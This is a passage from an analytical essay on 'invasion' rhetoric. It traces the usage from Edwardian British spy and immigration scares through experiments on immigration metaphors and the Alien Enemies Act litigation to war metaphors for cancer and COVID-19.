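In March 1909 Edmonds was the main witness on intelligence before a government committee on foreign espionage, and he had to admit that the police had never reported a single case to the War Office. Morrison found that the list of suspected cases Edmonds drew up for the next meeting relied heavily on reports from Le Queux's readers. In a typical entry, "a well-known novelist" reported almost running over a cyclist near Portsmouth who was studying a map and swore in German.

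The historian Thomas Boghardt later searched German records and found no such army of spies. Germany had persuaded a few residents to watch French shipping, and hardly any Germans in Britain would agree to spy on the British. The committee nevertheless recommended a new organisation, and the Secret Service Bureau, the predecessor of MI5 and MI6, began work in 1909. Its domestic section consisted of Vernon Kell, formerly Edmonds's deputy, and two staff.

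The war minister Richard Haldane, who chaired the committee, had told the Commons in July 1908 that there was not the slightest evidence of a large German spy network. Eight months later he told the committee it was "quite clear" that Germans were doing a great deal of reconnaissance. In a private letter of 1909 he called the stories reaching the War Office "almost always ridiculous", but he worried that a nervous public would not let him send the army abroad in a war. Morrison infers that Haldane gave way to the political climate rather than the evidence, and a three-man office would have been a small concession.

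Under the Official Secrets Act of 1889, prosecutors had to show that someone had entered a fort or dockyard in order to obtain information wrongfully. Edmonds gave the 1909 committee a draft replacement, and Parliament passed a new Act very quickly in 1911. Morrison's comparison of the two texts shows that the 1911 Act introduced a new principle, although Parliament had been told it did not. Courts could now convict a suspect of acting against the state on the basis of his "known character", without proof of any particular act. The list of protected places grew to include railways, roads and gasworks, the sort of targets that Le Queux's saboteurs blow up.

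### The "alien invasion"

In *The Alien Invasion* (1892), W. H. Wilkins also applied the word "invasion" to unarmed immigrants. He was secretary of the Association for Preventing the Immigration of Destitute Aliens, and he dedicated the book to the Earl of Dunraven for protecting the country "against the invasion of the destitute and worthless of other lands". He wrote that foreigners were arriving at a rate of 40,000 to 50,000 a year. He argued that they took work from the English, accepted conditions no English person would tolerate and pushed healthy young English people to emigrate. He compared Britain to a barrel, with someone "drawing out good wine and pouring in bad".

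Wilkins asked for "moderate" restriction and said he wanted Jews and Christians to support it together. He blamed the problem mainly on the Tsar's laws against Russian Jews, which he condemned, and on a new American law that kept out the poorest immigrants, whom he expected to come to Britain instead. By his own account, then, the people he called invaders were refugees with nowhere else to go. He also praised earlier immigrants with useful skills, such as the Huguenots (French Protestants) and Flemish weavers. Another campaigning book of the same year, *The Destitute Alien*, had a chapter on the "Huguenot and Flemish Invasion", according to an approving review in *The Spectator* (August 1892). So a writer could use "invasion" loosely, even for people whom other restrictionists admired.

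Wilkins's book cost half a crown, five times the price of Chesney's pamphlet, and belonged to a series on social questions. He printed a list of the trade unions that had condemned pauper immigration. The message reached a wider public through politicians and street campaigns. In 1901 William Stanley Shaw founded the British Brothers' League in the East End of London, where many of the immigrants had settled. Its slogan was "England for the English", and it soon allied with local Conservatives, who gained a popular cause in a poor district.

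Official investigators were less alarmed than the campaigners about immigration, as they were about a German landing. A royal commission reported in 1903 that the newcomers seldom depended on poor relief, though it blamed them for overcrowding in parts of east London and recommended some controls. In August 1905 Parliament passed the Aliens Act, which let officials turn away immigrants who seemed unable to support themselves, as well as some who were ill. The act exempted people fleeing religious or political persecution, but officials often refused them too. Balfour's government passed this law against the immigrant "invasion" within five months of assuring MPs that no army could conquer Britain.

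### What the stories can be shown to have caused

The strongest evidence that an invasion text changed policy comes from the spy scare. Le Queux's material is in the committee's file, so historians can trace it from a newspaper competition to an official recommendation. His fiction served as false evidence for a few officials and didn't have to change public opinion first. But the government had other reasons to want a secret service. Seligmann notes that the navy had only £500 a year for secret intelligence, far too little to find out what German shipyards were doing.

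Le Queux and Roberts failed to win conscription, their main goal. Britain did not introduce it until 1916, during the First World War. Chesney had hoped that his readers would join the Volunteers, the part-time reserve, but recruitment remained dismal. In 1895 Harmsworth stood for the Conservatives in Portsmouth, bought a local newspaper and ran a daily serial in it about a siege of the town, but he lost the election. Melby, in *Expert opinion and public pressure*, concludes that invasion stories had many readers and little political influence. He thinks people largely enjoyed them as spectacles set in their own streets, and letters from readers support him. For example, a Portsmouth veteran who was given a heroic death in Harmsworth's serial wrote in to say that he would have preferred a different kind of shell.

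Some writers took credit for decisions that others had already made. In Erskine Childers's novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two yachtsmen discover a German invasion plan. Childers added a postscript welcoming the government's new defence committee and naval programme, both of which were under way before the book came out.

Germany's naval buildup is the best explanation for the battleships. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 aimed at a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, and a law of 1908 raised the building rate to four large ships a year. Any British government would have responded somehow. Party competition and a press that had learned what sells help to explain why the demand was for eight ships and why it was so loud. Thirty-eight years of invasion stories may have made the public quicker to panic, but the number of ships came from Admiralty forecasts. The literary scholar A.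 Michael Matin, who thinks the stories mattered, concedes that their effect on attitudes and policy "must remain largely in the realm of speculation".

The Aliens Act is a similar case. Persecution in Russia, crowded housing, union pressure and Conservative electoral hopes would all have pushed towards a law even if nobody had written "invasion". Wilkins's book appeared thirteen years before the Act, and no document comparable to the spy file connects the two. The word probably made it easier to treat a housing and wages problem as a problem at the ports.

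British readers also read opposing views, which should have weakened the stories' effect if Amsalem and Zoizner's results on competing frames apply. *The Times* attacked "The Battle of Dorking" as alarmist. The Liberal MP William Harcourt wrote to the newspaper that he was "much more afraid of being run over by a hansom" cab than of being killed by a German. *William Le Queux and Russia* describes Le Queux as a man many contemporaries found ridiculous but too famous to ignore. In April 1909, at the height of the naval scare, P. G. Wodehouse published a comic novel in which nine armies invade England at once.

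### The same language, opposite policies

| | Invasion stories | Naval scare, 1909 | Spy scare, 1909 | "Alien invasion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A foreign army, usually German | The German navy | Germans living in Britain | Poor immigrants, mostly Jewish |
| Boundary | The Channel and the coast | The North Sea | The coast, already crossed | The ports |
| Hostile purpose | Yes, conquest | Inferred from shipbuilding | Yes, but almost wholly invented | No |
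| Threatened "we" | The nation and the empire | The nation | The nation | English workers |
| Remedy | A larger army | More battleships | Surveillance and powers of arrest | Turning people away |
| What followed | No conscription until 1916 | Eight dreadnoughts | Secret Service Bureau, Official Secrets Act | Aliens Act |

Wilkins blamed immigrants for harm but did not say that they meant any, so the immigration scare lacked the feature of hostile purpose. It still ended in a law, while Chesney and Le Queux, who used the fullest invasion frames, did not get the army they asked for, so having all five features evidently does not make a scare more effective.

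The government's response to alarm depended on what it could control. No British law could stop Germany from launching ships, so Parliament paid for more British ones. But a port officer could turn away a penniless passenger, and a minister could stop a tunnel. Fear of invasion therefore led the government to block the Channel tunnel in 1882 and to speed up shipbuilding in 1909.

Germans living in Britain were feared both as possible soldiers and as immigrants. Within days of the outbreak of war in August 1914, Parliament passed the Aliens Restriction Act. It allowed the authorities to search and intern foreigners without trial, and anyone whose nationality was in doubt had to prove that they were not an alien. In 1915 Le Queux demanded camps for the Germans who remained free, including those who had married English women and lived quietly among their neighbours for years.

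## Immigration described as an invasion

American politicians were calling Chinese immigration an invasion before W. H. Wilkins described immigration that way in Britain. In 1878 the delegates rewriting California's constitution petitioned Congress about the arrival of Chinese labourers, which they described, in the Supreme Court's later summary, as "approaching the character of an Oriental invasion". In Pierton Dooner's novel *Last Days of the Republic* (1880), Chinese labourers in America form an army and conquer the country. Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering in 1882, and in 1888 it cancelled the certificates that had let those already living in America return from visits abroad.

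Chae Chan Ping, a labourer who had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years, was at sea when that change took effect, and officials refused to let him land. He sued and lost. In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), Justice Stephen Field wrote that a country may defend itself against foreign encroachment whether it comes from a hostile state or from "vast hordes of its people crowding in upon us". If the government thought such foreigners dangerous, judges had to accept its view, even in peacetime. Field held that a government may refuse entry to foreigners at any time, so he didn't need to find that an invasion was under way.

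A century later, in 1992, Patrick Buchanan went to the border near San Diego while seeking the Republican presidential nomination and complained of an "illegal invasion". In 1994, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 187, which would have denied illegal immigrants public schooling and most public health care, but a federal court blocked most of it. The linguist Otto Santa Ana found that the *Los Angeles Times* in those years mostly portrayed immigration as dangerous water and immigrants as animals, and less often portrayed immigrants as invaders.

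Donald Trump made "invasion" the best known of these metaphors, though he used it less often at rallies than its fame suggests. In *Animals vs. Armies*, the linguist Christopher Hart cites a *USA Today* analysis that found 19 uses across 64 rallies between 2017 and 2019. His campaign used the word more in advertising. *The New York Times* found it in more than 2,000 of the campaign's Facebook advertisements from the first seven months of 2019.

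In May 2019 Trump told a rally that he had been "badly criticized for using the word invasion", and then used the word again. Hart observes that people who defend a contested metaphor in this way often end up denying that it is a metaphor. The *Express*, a British newspaper, did so when it defended David Cameron, who as prime minister had spoken of a "swarm" of migrants crossing the Mediterranean. It quoted a dictionary definition and called the word entirely appropriate. The claim that immigration literally is an invasion is also useful to a politician because American law gives the government extra powers during one.

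### One word and a wall

In *Linguistic Metaphors Shape Attitudes towards Immigration*, participants read about a town whose immigrant workforce had grown. Depending on the version, the passage called this growth an "increase", a "boost", an "invasion" or a "flood". Participants' attitudes to the change and predictions about its economic effects varied with the wording. The choice of word also closed much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Further analysis suggested that participants weren't simply reacting to the words' pleasant or unpleasant associations.

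That effect is much larger than expected from the pooled research on metaphorical words. The design may explain part of the difference. "Boost" makes the newcomers sound good for the town and "invasion" makes them sound terrible, so comparing the two will show a wider gap than an editor could produce by replacing "increase" with "invasion". The finding about political parties is surprising enough that another team should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

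In *Walls Block Waves*, Jimenez, Arndt and Landau studied how the flood metaphor relates to support for a wall on the Mexican border. They reasoned that people who think of immigration as water will like the idea of a barrier, because barriers stop water. They first compared 4,067 social media posts. Posts in favour of the wall contained more words for waves, floods and tides than posts against it. They also contained more than posts that opposed immigration without mentioning a wall, so general hostility to immigrants doesn't account for the difference.

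The posts can't show that the metaphor came before support for the wall. Someone who already wants a wall has a good reason to talk about floods, just as Le Queux kept his remedy and changed the invader to suit it. The two experiments that followed, with a total of 737 participants, are better evidence. Reading the flood metaphor raised support for the wall when Jimenez and colleagues controlled for political attitudes, which roughly means comparing people with similar politics. This is reasonable, because politics explains so much of what Americans think about the wall that a small effect of wording can be hard to detect. But it also adds a choice to the analysis, and results that depend on such choices tend to be fragile.

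The "flood" metaphor has every feature of an invasion frame except hostile intent. If the wall result holds up, a writer can use the metaphor to build support for exclusion without portraying immigrants as enemies.

### A British test that went the other way

British politicians and newspapers have also used these metaphors. Margaret Thatcher spoke in 1978 of people's fear of being "swamped", and in 2014 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, described towns as "under siege". In July 2015 the *Daily Express* demanded that the government send in the army to halt a "migrant invasion" at Calais. To test whether such language works, Hart wrote three versions of a short news story, modelled on real articles and laid out like an online newspaper. One used army metaphors, one used animal and disease metaphors, and the control used literal language.

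His 170 British participants then rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Four fitted the army metaphor, including "It makes sense to use the military to defend borders against immigration", and four fitted the animal and disease version, including a proposal to quarantine new arrivals. Finally, they explained in their own words what had influenced their answers.

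| Version | Typical wording | Readers | Average agreement | Readers who pointed to the article's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | "an army of immigrants invading the country" | 57 | 4.04 | 14% |
| Animals and disease | "a plague of immigrants swarming into the country" | 55 | 4.15 | 31% |
| Literal | "a line of immigrants coming into the country" | 58 | 4.53 | 2% |

Hart had predicted that both metaphors would make readers more hostile. Instead, readers of either metaphor averaged 4.09, against 4.53 for readers of the literal version. The metaphors also did not steer people towards matching policies, since readers of the army version were no keener on military measures than on quarantine. Hart concludes that "extreme" metaphors, which are obviously both metaphorical and offensive, provoke a backlash. Several participants described this reaction. One complained of "horrible language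 like 'onslaught'", and another reported that the aggressive tone had increased their sympathy for the immigrants.

The evidence for a backlash is weak. The gap of 0.44 points is an effect size of about 0.2, and Hart counted it as significant at a threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. It passes that threshold only if one counts gaps in one direction, and he had predicted a gap in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about one time in six. His data fit anything from a backlash of about half a standard deviation to an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in the direction he originally expected. They are evidence against the idea that a paragraph describing immigrants as armies makes people much more hostile, but only weak evidence that it makes people kinder.

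The literal version was also fairly alarming. It said that immigration was at an "unprecedentedly high level", that this raised serious questions for the country and that the government wanted to stop it. As in the crime experiments by Steen and colleagues, the content may have already influenced readers so much that the metaphors could add little.

Timing may also have affected the results. Hart collected all his answers on 5 August 2019, two days after a gunman who had written of a "Hispanic invasion of Texas" killed 23 people in El Paso. The attack was widely reported, and people who read about an "army of immigrants invading" may have reacted against the phrase more strongly than they would have a month earlier.

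A Dutch experiment by Amber Boeynaems and colleagues on right-wing populist rhetoric against immigration also found a boomerang effect, in which a message moves people away from the position it promotes. Figurative language pushed away some populist voters, the people such rhetoric is supposed to please. One possible reason is that these voters already agreed with the plain claim, so a metaphor could add little to their agreement but could make the speaker seem to exaggerate.

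### Why the experiments disagree

Hart suggests that the difference depends on how familiar the metaphor is. "Flood" is so common in writing about immigration that readers can overlook it, while an "onslaught" of people who "march" across the border is hard to miss. If so, one ordinary word could persuade readers when seven lurid ones in a paragraph would not. This explanation fits the one-word study, the wall study and Hart's own result, and it implies that critics of the press focus too much on the most outrageous headlines.

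An American experiment doesn't fit this explanation. Hart reports that the political scientist Stephen Utych (2018) tested a text that called illegal immigration a disease and a poison plaguing the body of the nation, which is as extreme as anything in the British story. Compared with a literal text that was also biased against immigrants, it made readers more disgusted and angrier, and those emotions made their views on immigration harsher. Something other than extremity must explain why the British readers reacted differently.

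A related idea is that people resist a metaphor once they notice it. In the first crime experiment, hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence, yet it influenced their answers. In Hart's experiment, 22% of those who read a metaphorical version complained about the language, and the metaphors failed. But participants who read about swarms and plagues complained twice as often as those who read about armies, and their answers were, if anything, slightly more hostile to immigrants. If noticing the metaphor caused the backlash, the swarm readers should have been more sympathetic. The theory is also unsettled, because Gerard Steen, who led the crime experiments with a literal control, has argued that only openly metaphorical language can change opinions.

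Prior attitudes surely matter, but the experiments differ on how. In Hart's sample, conservatives averaged 5.45 and liberals 3.51, a gap more than four times as wide as that between the metaphors and the plain text. Most people in Britain and America already have a view on immigration, whereas nobody had a view about crime in the invented city of Addison. Yet the Addison metaphors moved Democrats but not Republicans, the two parties moved closer together in the one-word immigration study, and Hart found no political group more open to metaphor than another. Hart's finding is weak evidence, because only about 35 of his participants were conservatives, or roughly a dozen for each version of the story.

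Small samples are probably the best explanation for the mixed results. With groups the size of Hart's, chance typically moves the difference between the averages by about 0.3 points on his scale. A true effect of 0.1, around the average for metaphors in politics, would be a difference of only 0.2 points, so the experiment could easily have shown a small effect in the opposite direction. It had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting even a true effect of 0.2. The wall experiments were larger, but even with all 737 people in just two equal groups, they would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. Experiments like these will produce some positive results, some null results and an occasional reversal even if the true effect is the same small size in every one.

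These studies also can't show whether invasion language changes beliefs more than policy preferences, as the pooled results on metaphor suggest it should. In the one-word study, both attitudes and economic predictions shifted. The wall experiments were about a policy. Hart asked about beliefs, such as whether immigrants "are often hostile and aggressive", and about policy preferences, such as whether officials should interrogate them on arrival, but he averaged the two together.

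### Which metaphors spread

Social media shows which metaphors people choose to write and pass on, rather than ones a researcher has chosen for an experiment. In *When People are Floods*, Julia Mendelsohn and Ceren Budak (2025) analysed about 400,000 American tweets about immigration for seven kinds of metaphor, including water, vermin and war. They used language models to score each tweet on both its individual words and its overall meaning, so that they could detect a tweet that treats migrants as vermin without using the word.

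Conservatives used dehumanising metaphors more than liberals did, but the size of the gap varied widely between metaphors. Tweets that likened immigrants to creatures drew more retweets, and the link was strongest when the writer was liberal. A likely explanation is that many liberals repeated the metaphors to criticise them. When Cameron spoke of a "swarm", the Labour politician Harriet Harman replied that he should remember he was "talking about people, not insects", and people who shared her reply also spread the comparison to insects.

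Mendelsohn and Budak found that tweets with creature metaphors are shared more, but their results don't show that the metaphors are the cause. These metaphors may be more common in tweets about stories that people would have shared anyway, such as a president's latest insult. Still, if outrage helps to spread an image, the harshest metaphors could become familiar partly through the people who hate them. An experiment with a single reading, like the British one, can't measure that effect.

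### Where "invasion" is a legal term

All this research treats "invasion" as a way of talking. Trump used it that way in February 2019, when he announced a national emergency at the border to spend military money on the wall. He told reporters that drugs, traffickers and gangs were an "invasion of our country", but the laws he was using only required him to declare an emergency, so he could have moved the money without using the word.

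Other American laws do turn on the word. The Constitution mentions invasion in several places, and an act of 1798 adds another:

| Provision | What an invasion permits or requires | Who has recently relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Article I, section 9 | The government may suspend *habeas corpus*, a prisoner's right to challenge detention before a judge | Nobody, though the White House adviser Stephen Miller said in May 2025 that officials were looking at it |
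| Article I, section 10 | A state that is "actually invaded" may wage war without the consent of Congress | Texas |
| Article IV, section 4 | The federal government must protect each state against it | Texas in 2022, Trump in January 2025 |
| Alien Enemies Act (1798) | The president may detain and remove citizens of the hostile country | Trump in March 2025 |

States have tried to use these clauses before. In the 1990s California, New York and others sued the federal government over the cost of illegal immigration, arguing among other things that it had failed to protect them from invasion, and lost. In *Padavan v. United States* (1996), the federal appeals court in New York held that foreign policy and defence were matters for the elected branches. It also said that the clause protects a state from armed hostility by another political entity, such as a foreign country.

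Texas revived the argument in November 2022, when Governor Greg Abbott wrote to President Joe Biden invoking the Constitution's promise of protection "against Invasion", according to a footnote in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2025), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In late 2023 the state passed SB 4, which makes illegal entry across the Rio Grande a state crime, although immigration is normally a federal matter. The full Fifth Circuit lifted a block on the law in spring 2026, according to *Full Fifth Circuit Nixes Block on Texas SB 4* (Arthur, 2026), an article for a group that favours less immigration. One of the judges, James Ho, wrote separately that the law was within the state's "war power".

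On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed *Guaranteeing the States Protection Against Invasion*, a proclamation declaring "that an invasion is ongoing at the southern border". He used that finding to deny asylum to people who crossed there illegally. A federal judge in Washington ruled in July 2025 that a proclamation could not override the asylum laws, and the government appealed.

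### The Alien Enemies Act

Trump made his most ambitious use of the word on 14 March 2025, when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act. The Act lets the president arrest and remove citizens of a hostile country who are at least fourteen years old and have not become Americans. It applies only in a declared war, or when a "foreign nation or government" carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" against American territory. Presidents had previously used it three times, in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. *Immigration and Citizenship*, a page on the litigation by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that opposes Trump's use of the Act, points out that earlier presidents had always applied it to all the citizens of an enemy nation, never to a selected group.

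Trump's proclamation targeted members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan prison gang that had grown into a large criminal organisation. As Elrod (2026) recounts in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, the ruling that later ended the main case, Trump found that the Venezuelan authorities had given up so much territory to the gang that they had created a "hybrid criminal state", which was invading the United States through mass illegal migration, irregular warfare and drug trafficking. He added that the gang was acting partly at the direction of the Venezuelan government. That claim was legally essential because the Act doesn't cover a criminal gang acting on its own. According to the law professor Stephen Vladeck, a critic of the proclamation, the administration's own intelligence agencies had rejected the claimed link between the gang and the government.

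The government published the proclamation on 15 March, when it was already preparing to fly people out. James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, ordered a halt the same day. The planes did not turn back, and the government delivered 137 Venezuelans removed under the Act to a prison in El Salvador. They stayed there until a prisoner exchange in July sent them to Venezuela.

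Over the following months, even judges Trump had appointed disagreed about what his proclamation meant. In southern Texas, Fernando Rodriguez ruled that an invasion meant an organised armed attack and that the gang's crimes did not qualify. In Pennsylvania, Stephanie Haines accepted that there had been a "predatory incursion". In Los Angeles, John Holcomb thought the president had the authority but had to give people more notice.

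The Supreme Court did not decide that question. On 7 April 2025 it ruled by five votes to four that detainees had to bring their cases in the district where the government was holding them. It also ruled that the government had to give them enough notice to do so. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 19 April, the Court ordered officials in northern Texas not to remove a group of detainees, after lawyers warned that the officials were about to do so without proper notice. It then sent the Texas case back to the Fifth Circuit.

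### The argument over who decides

On 2 September 2025, Judge Leslie Southwick wrote for a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel that Tren de Aragua's activities were neither an invasion nor a predatory incursion, because both require at least some military action. Casemine's *Defining “Invasion” and “Predatory Incursion” Under the Alien Enemies Act*, a legal commentary, notes that the panel also provisionally accepted the government's seven days' notice. Andrew Oldham dissented. Four weeks later the full court threw out the decision and agreed to rehear the case. In the order, Judge Ho complained that the panel was telling the president he could not treat illegal entry as an invasion.

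Ho makes the fullest case for the president in his later *W.M.M.* opinion. Everyone accepts, he argues, that judges may not question whether a war exists once Congress has declared one. He reasons that because the Alien Enemies Act lists invasion alongside declared war as grounds for using the same powers, judges should give a president's proclamation of invasion the same respect. He adds that the Act also covers threatened invasions by a foreign power, and that judges are badly placed to assess a threat. He relies on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), in which the Supreme Court let the government deport a German three years after Germany had surrendered. He also cites an 1827 decision for the point that the president's evidence of an imminent invasion might be too secret to show a court.

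There are good replies to this argument. A declaration of war is a formal act, so a judge can tell whether Congress has passed one without judging whether it was wise. Whether a gang's drug dealing amounts to an invasion depends partly on facts, which a president may know better, and partly on what Congress meant by the word in 1798, a kind of question judges routinely answer. In *Ludecke* the Court left questions of interpretation to judges, and it repeated the point in April 2025. The 1827 case arose from the War of 1812, when a British army was actually attacking. Ho also quotes *Padavan* on the courts' reluctance to rule on invasions, but omits its view that an invasion requires armed hostility.

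The dispute is therefore over whether judges define "invasion" in the Act or the president decides that one exists. If Ho is right, the president can meet the legal condition for these powers by calling migration an invasion. If Southwick is right, the word has a fixed meaning, and calling migration an invasion has no legal effect.

### Where the cases stood in December 2026

The full Fifth Circuit dismissed the case on 13 August 2026 without deciding the question. The government had already deported the three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law, as ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reported, so the court could no longer grant them any relief. Elrod wrote for 15 of the 17 judges, who also refused to let five other detainees replace the plaintiffs on appeal. The trial court may still allow it. Ho agreed that the case was over but would have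 ruled for Trump anyway, and Oldham thought the plaintiffs were wrong on the merits.

Vladeck considers this a defeat for the administration. As far as is publicly known, it has removed nobody under the Act since 15 March 2025. After losing before the panel, it asked the full Fifth Circuit for a new hearing instead of going straight to the Supreme Court, and Vladeck infers that it expected to lose there. His reading is plausible, although the government may have found that ordinary immigration law was enough. It also avoided a binding ruling against the proclamation, so this president or a later one could try the same theory again.

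The government has since ended another case in the same way. On 9 November 2026 the Justice Department asked to drop its appeal against Holcomb's order in Los Angeles, before either side had filed a brief. *DOJ Drops Appeal of Injunction Blocking Alien Enemies Act Deportations* (Laila, 2026), an article from a strongly pro-Trump website, quotes the filing. Dropping the appeal leaves Holcomb's order in place and may let the government avoid a ruling from the appeals court for the western states.

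Two disputes from the first flights, neither of which depends on the meaning of "invasion", went to the federal appeals court in Washington that autumn. Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit grapples with allowing Boasberg to continue contempt inquiry*, reported that all the court's active judges heard arguments on 29 September about whether Boasberg may continue investigating officials for contempt of court. Kurtz (2026), in *Appeals Courts Slowly Awaken to Trump II Threat*, a commentary hostile to the administration, had the strong impression that most of them would let him. The other dispute concerns an order that the government help the deported Venezuelans return. Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* describes two of the judges disagreeing about it at the hearing.

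### Persuading voters and unlocking powers

A politician who says "invasion" at a rally is trying to persuade listeners. Some ignore the word, some agree a little more than before, and a few may recoil from it. A president who uses the same word in a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act doesn't need to change anyone's opinion. If the courts let the proclamation stand, officials can remove Venezuelans as young as fourteen without the usual immigration hearing. The 137 men sent to El Salvador under the proclamation lost those hearings within a day of the president signing it.

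Alarming language normally takes time to change what a government can do, because legislators must first pass a law. Britain's Aliens Act of 1905 followed years of invasion talk, and MPs had to draft the new powers and vote on them. Americans who talked of a Chinese invasion also needed Congress to pass the exclusion laws. In 2025, however, the Alien Enemies Act was already law, and a president only had to declare that its conditions had been met.

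"Invasion" also has to meet a stricter standard in law, because judges can require proof of claims that a crowd will accept without question. Trump could leave it vague at a rally who the invaders were and who had sent them, but in the proclamation he had to name a group and tie it to a foreign government. His critics attacked that link first. The tiny average effect of metaphorical words in experiments is not evidence of how much force the word has in law, and a ruling against the proclamation would not show whether the word wins votes.

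The two uses may still reinforce each other. After thirty years of hearing "invasion" applied to immigrants, a judge or official may find the legal claim less strange, though no experiment has tested this. Politicians have also begun to propose laws that depend on the word. In 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Trump's attempt to limit birthright citizenship, the rule that almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen. The Court had recognised an exception in 1898 for children born to enemies during a hostile occupation. In July, as Ho's opinion notes, Senator Jim Banks published an article arguing that the way to fix birthright citizenship was to declare a foreign invasion. Representative Brandon Gill proposed a similar bill, under which the citizenship of a child born to illegal immigrants would depend on whether a declaration of invasion was in force at the time.

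## War language for disease, climate change and invasive species

Doctors, politicians and ecologists use the language of war for tumours, climate change and juniper trees. Nobody can ask which government sent these, as a judge can when a president says that migrants are invading.

These threats fit the invasion frame unevenly. A virus is an outsider that crosses borders and enters bodies, but it has no intentions, and critics of the war metaphor pointed out in 2020 that it can't sign an armistice. Cancer cells grow from the patient's own tissue, so they aren't outsiders. Climate change has no outsider and no boundary, since the people it threatens burn much of the fuel that causes it. A "war on climate change" is therefore a military metaphor but not an invasion frame. An introduced plant does come from elsewhere, though people usually brought it. In all these cases, part of the remedy is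 for people to change their own behavior, and war language may be a poor way to ask for that.

### Cancer as an enemy

Much of cancer prevention means giving things up. The psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz suspected that people don't associate restraint with fighting, so calling cancer an enemy might make restraint seem irrelevant. In *The war on prevention* (2014) they tested this with health information that differed only in a few words. People who read the enemy version were less willing to limit habits that raise the risk of cancer. Hauser told Cancer Today that five key words in a paragraph, such as "hostile" and "enemy uprising", were enough to weaken people's intentions to avoid red meat, alcohol and high-fat food. Schwarz told USC Today that such "soft" behaviours feel wrong in a battle, where people expect big weapons.

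Hauser himself called these "small studies", and pooled experiments on political metaphors found no reliable effect on intentions, so it would be surprising if five words had such a large effect.

War language might still help if it made people watchful. Hauser and Schwarz (2019), in *The War on Prevention II*, tested for this benefit and two possible costs in four experiments with Americans recruited online. In two of them (196 and 341 participants), people read about Susan, a school bus driver whose doctor would either "treat her cancer" or "fight the cancer that has invaded and attacked her body". In the other two (234 and 200 participants), people read about a man named Joe, whose illness was described as either a "battle" or a "journey".

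In all four experiments, readers of the battle version expected the patient to have a harder time. In one of the Joe experiments, they also agreed more with fatalistic statements, such as that people who are meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do. The battle version did not have the hoped-for benefit of making readers quicker to say they would see a doctor about a worrying change in their own bodies.

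The result on difficulty is weaker than four successes out of four suggest. The battle version of Susan's story also called her tumour "malignant", which the plain version did not, and that word alone could frighten a reader. Joe's readers had to rate how gruelling his "battle" or his "journey" would be, so the question contained the metaphor. The fatalism result has a problem too, because 23 people in the battle group quit the survey before reaching those questions, against 13 in the journey group. Hauser and Schwarz doubt that this affected the answers, but the two groups may no longer have been alike.

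Blame is another possible harm. In a 2018 experiment by Rose Hendricks and colleagues, people who read about a cancer "battle" were more likely to think that the patient would feel guilty if he did not recover, while "journey" readers more often expected him to make his peace with the illness. Hauser and Schwarz tested for related effects but found that readers credited the patient with as much control over her recovery, and expected as much effort from her, in either version. Some patients take pride in being fighters and find company among others who feel the same, while others use the same words to describe defeat.

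Fighting language has also made people more willing to protect their health in some experiments. Hauser and Schwarz cite one in which describing flu as a beast, a riot, an army or a weed made people more willing to get vaccinated, and another in which pamphlets that portrayed the sun as hostile made people more willing to wear sunscreen. It is easier to think of a vaccine or sunscreen as a defence against an attacker than to think of eating less steak that way. The flu image did not have to be military, though, since "weed" also helped.

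Schwarz adds that battle metaphors seem to bring in donations for cancer research. If so, charities have a good reason to keep using them, even though the metaphors may not benefit readers' health.

### At war with a virus

In February 2020 the Chinese leader Xi Jinping promised to win a "people's war" against the new coronavirus. A month later Emmanuel Macron told the French six times in one address that they were at war, and Boris Johnson and Donald Trump soon presented themselves as wartime leaders. *Metaphorical framing of the COVID-19 pandemic in Pakistan* reports the same language in the editorials of three English-language newspapers, which described the disease as an "alien" and an "outsider" as well as an enemy.

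Critics feared that people who believed they were at war would put up with authoritarian government. *The Influence of Metaphorical Framing on Emotions and Reasoning* (Roberts and Bolognesi, 2024) recounts how Matt Hancock, then the British health secretary, spoke of "a war against an invisible killer" when he introduced the government's response, which included a bill to let the police detain people who might be infectious. He was announcing measures that the government had already chosen, and the speech alone can't show whether war talk won them any support.

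Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi (2021), in *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, tested the critics' fear in June 2020, just after Italy's first lockdown. They gave 202 Italians six short texts about problems such as false news and a contact-tracing app. One group of 106 read versions with four to six war expressions in each text, and the other 96 read plain versions. After each text, participants chose three statements from a list of six. Three of the six suited a wartime outlook, such as suspending civil liberties for a while. Out of a possible 18 wartime choices, the war group averaged 3.37 and the plain group 3.04.

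Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. But the gap corresponds to an effect size (*d*) of about 0.15, close to what one would expect from the pooled experiments, and a study of this size had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of war language on authoritarianism, but provides little evidence about whether there is a small one. Both groups scored low, but most participants were students and they leaned left on average, so they were unlikely to want emergency rule in any case.

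Within the war group, people further to the right picked more wartime options, as did those who got their news from social media and "independent" channels. Neither pattern appeared in the plain group. Panzeri and colleagues conclude that a metaphor persuades only those whose opinions or tastes already suit it. In the Addison crime experiments, the metaphor influenced Democrats but not Republicans. The Italian analysis was exploratory and included few right-wing participants, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed.

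Schnepf and Christmann (2022), in *It’s a war! It’s a battle! It’s a fight!*, expected military words to raise both fear and support for restrictions. They compared them with "struggle", which sounds about as unpleasant but not military, in invented newspaper articles:

- **United States, April 2020 (174 people after exclusions):** "battle" did not raise fear or support for curfews or masks. "Struggle" readers thought that the virus was spreading a little faster, and more of them supported compulsory social distancing.
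- **Germany, July 2020 (476 people):** "war" and "struggle" made no overall difference to fear, perceived spread or support for restrictions.
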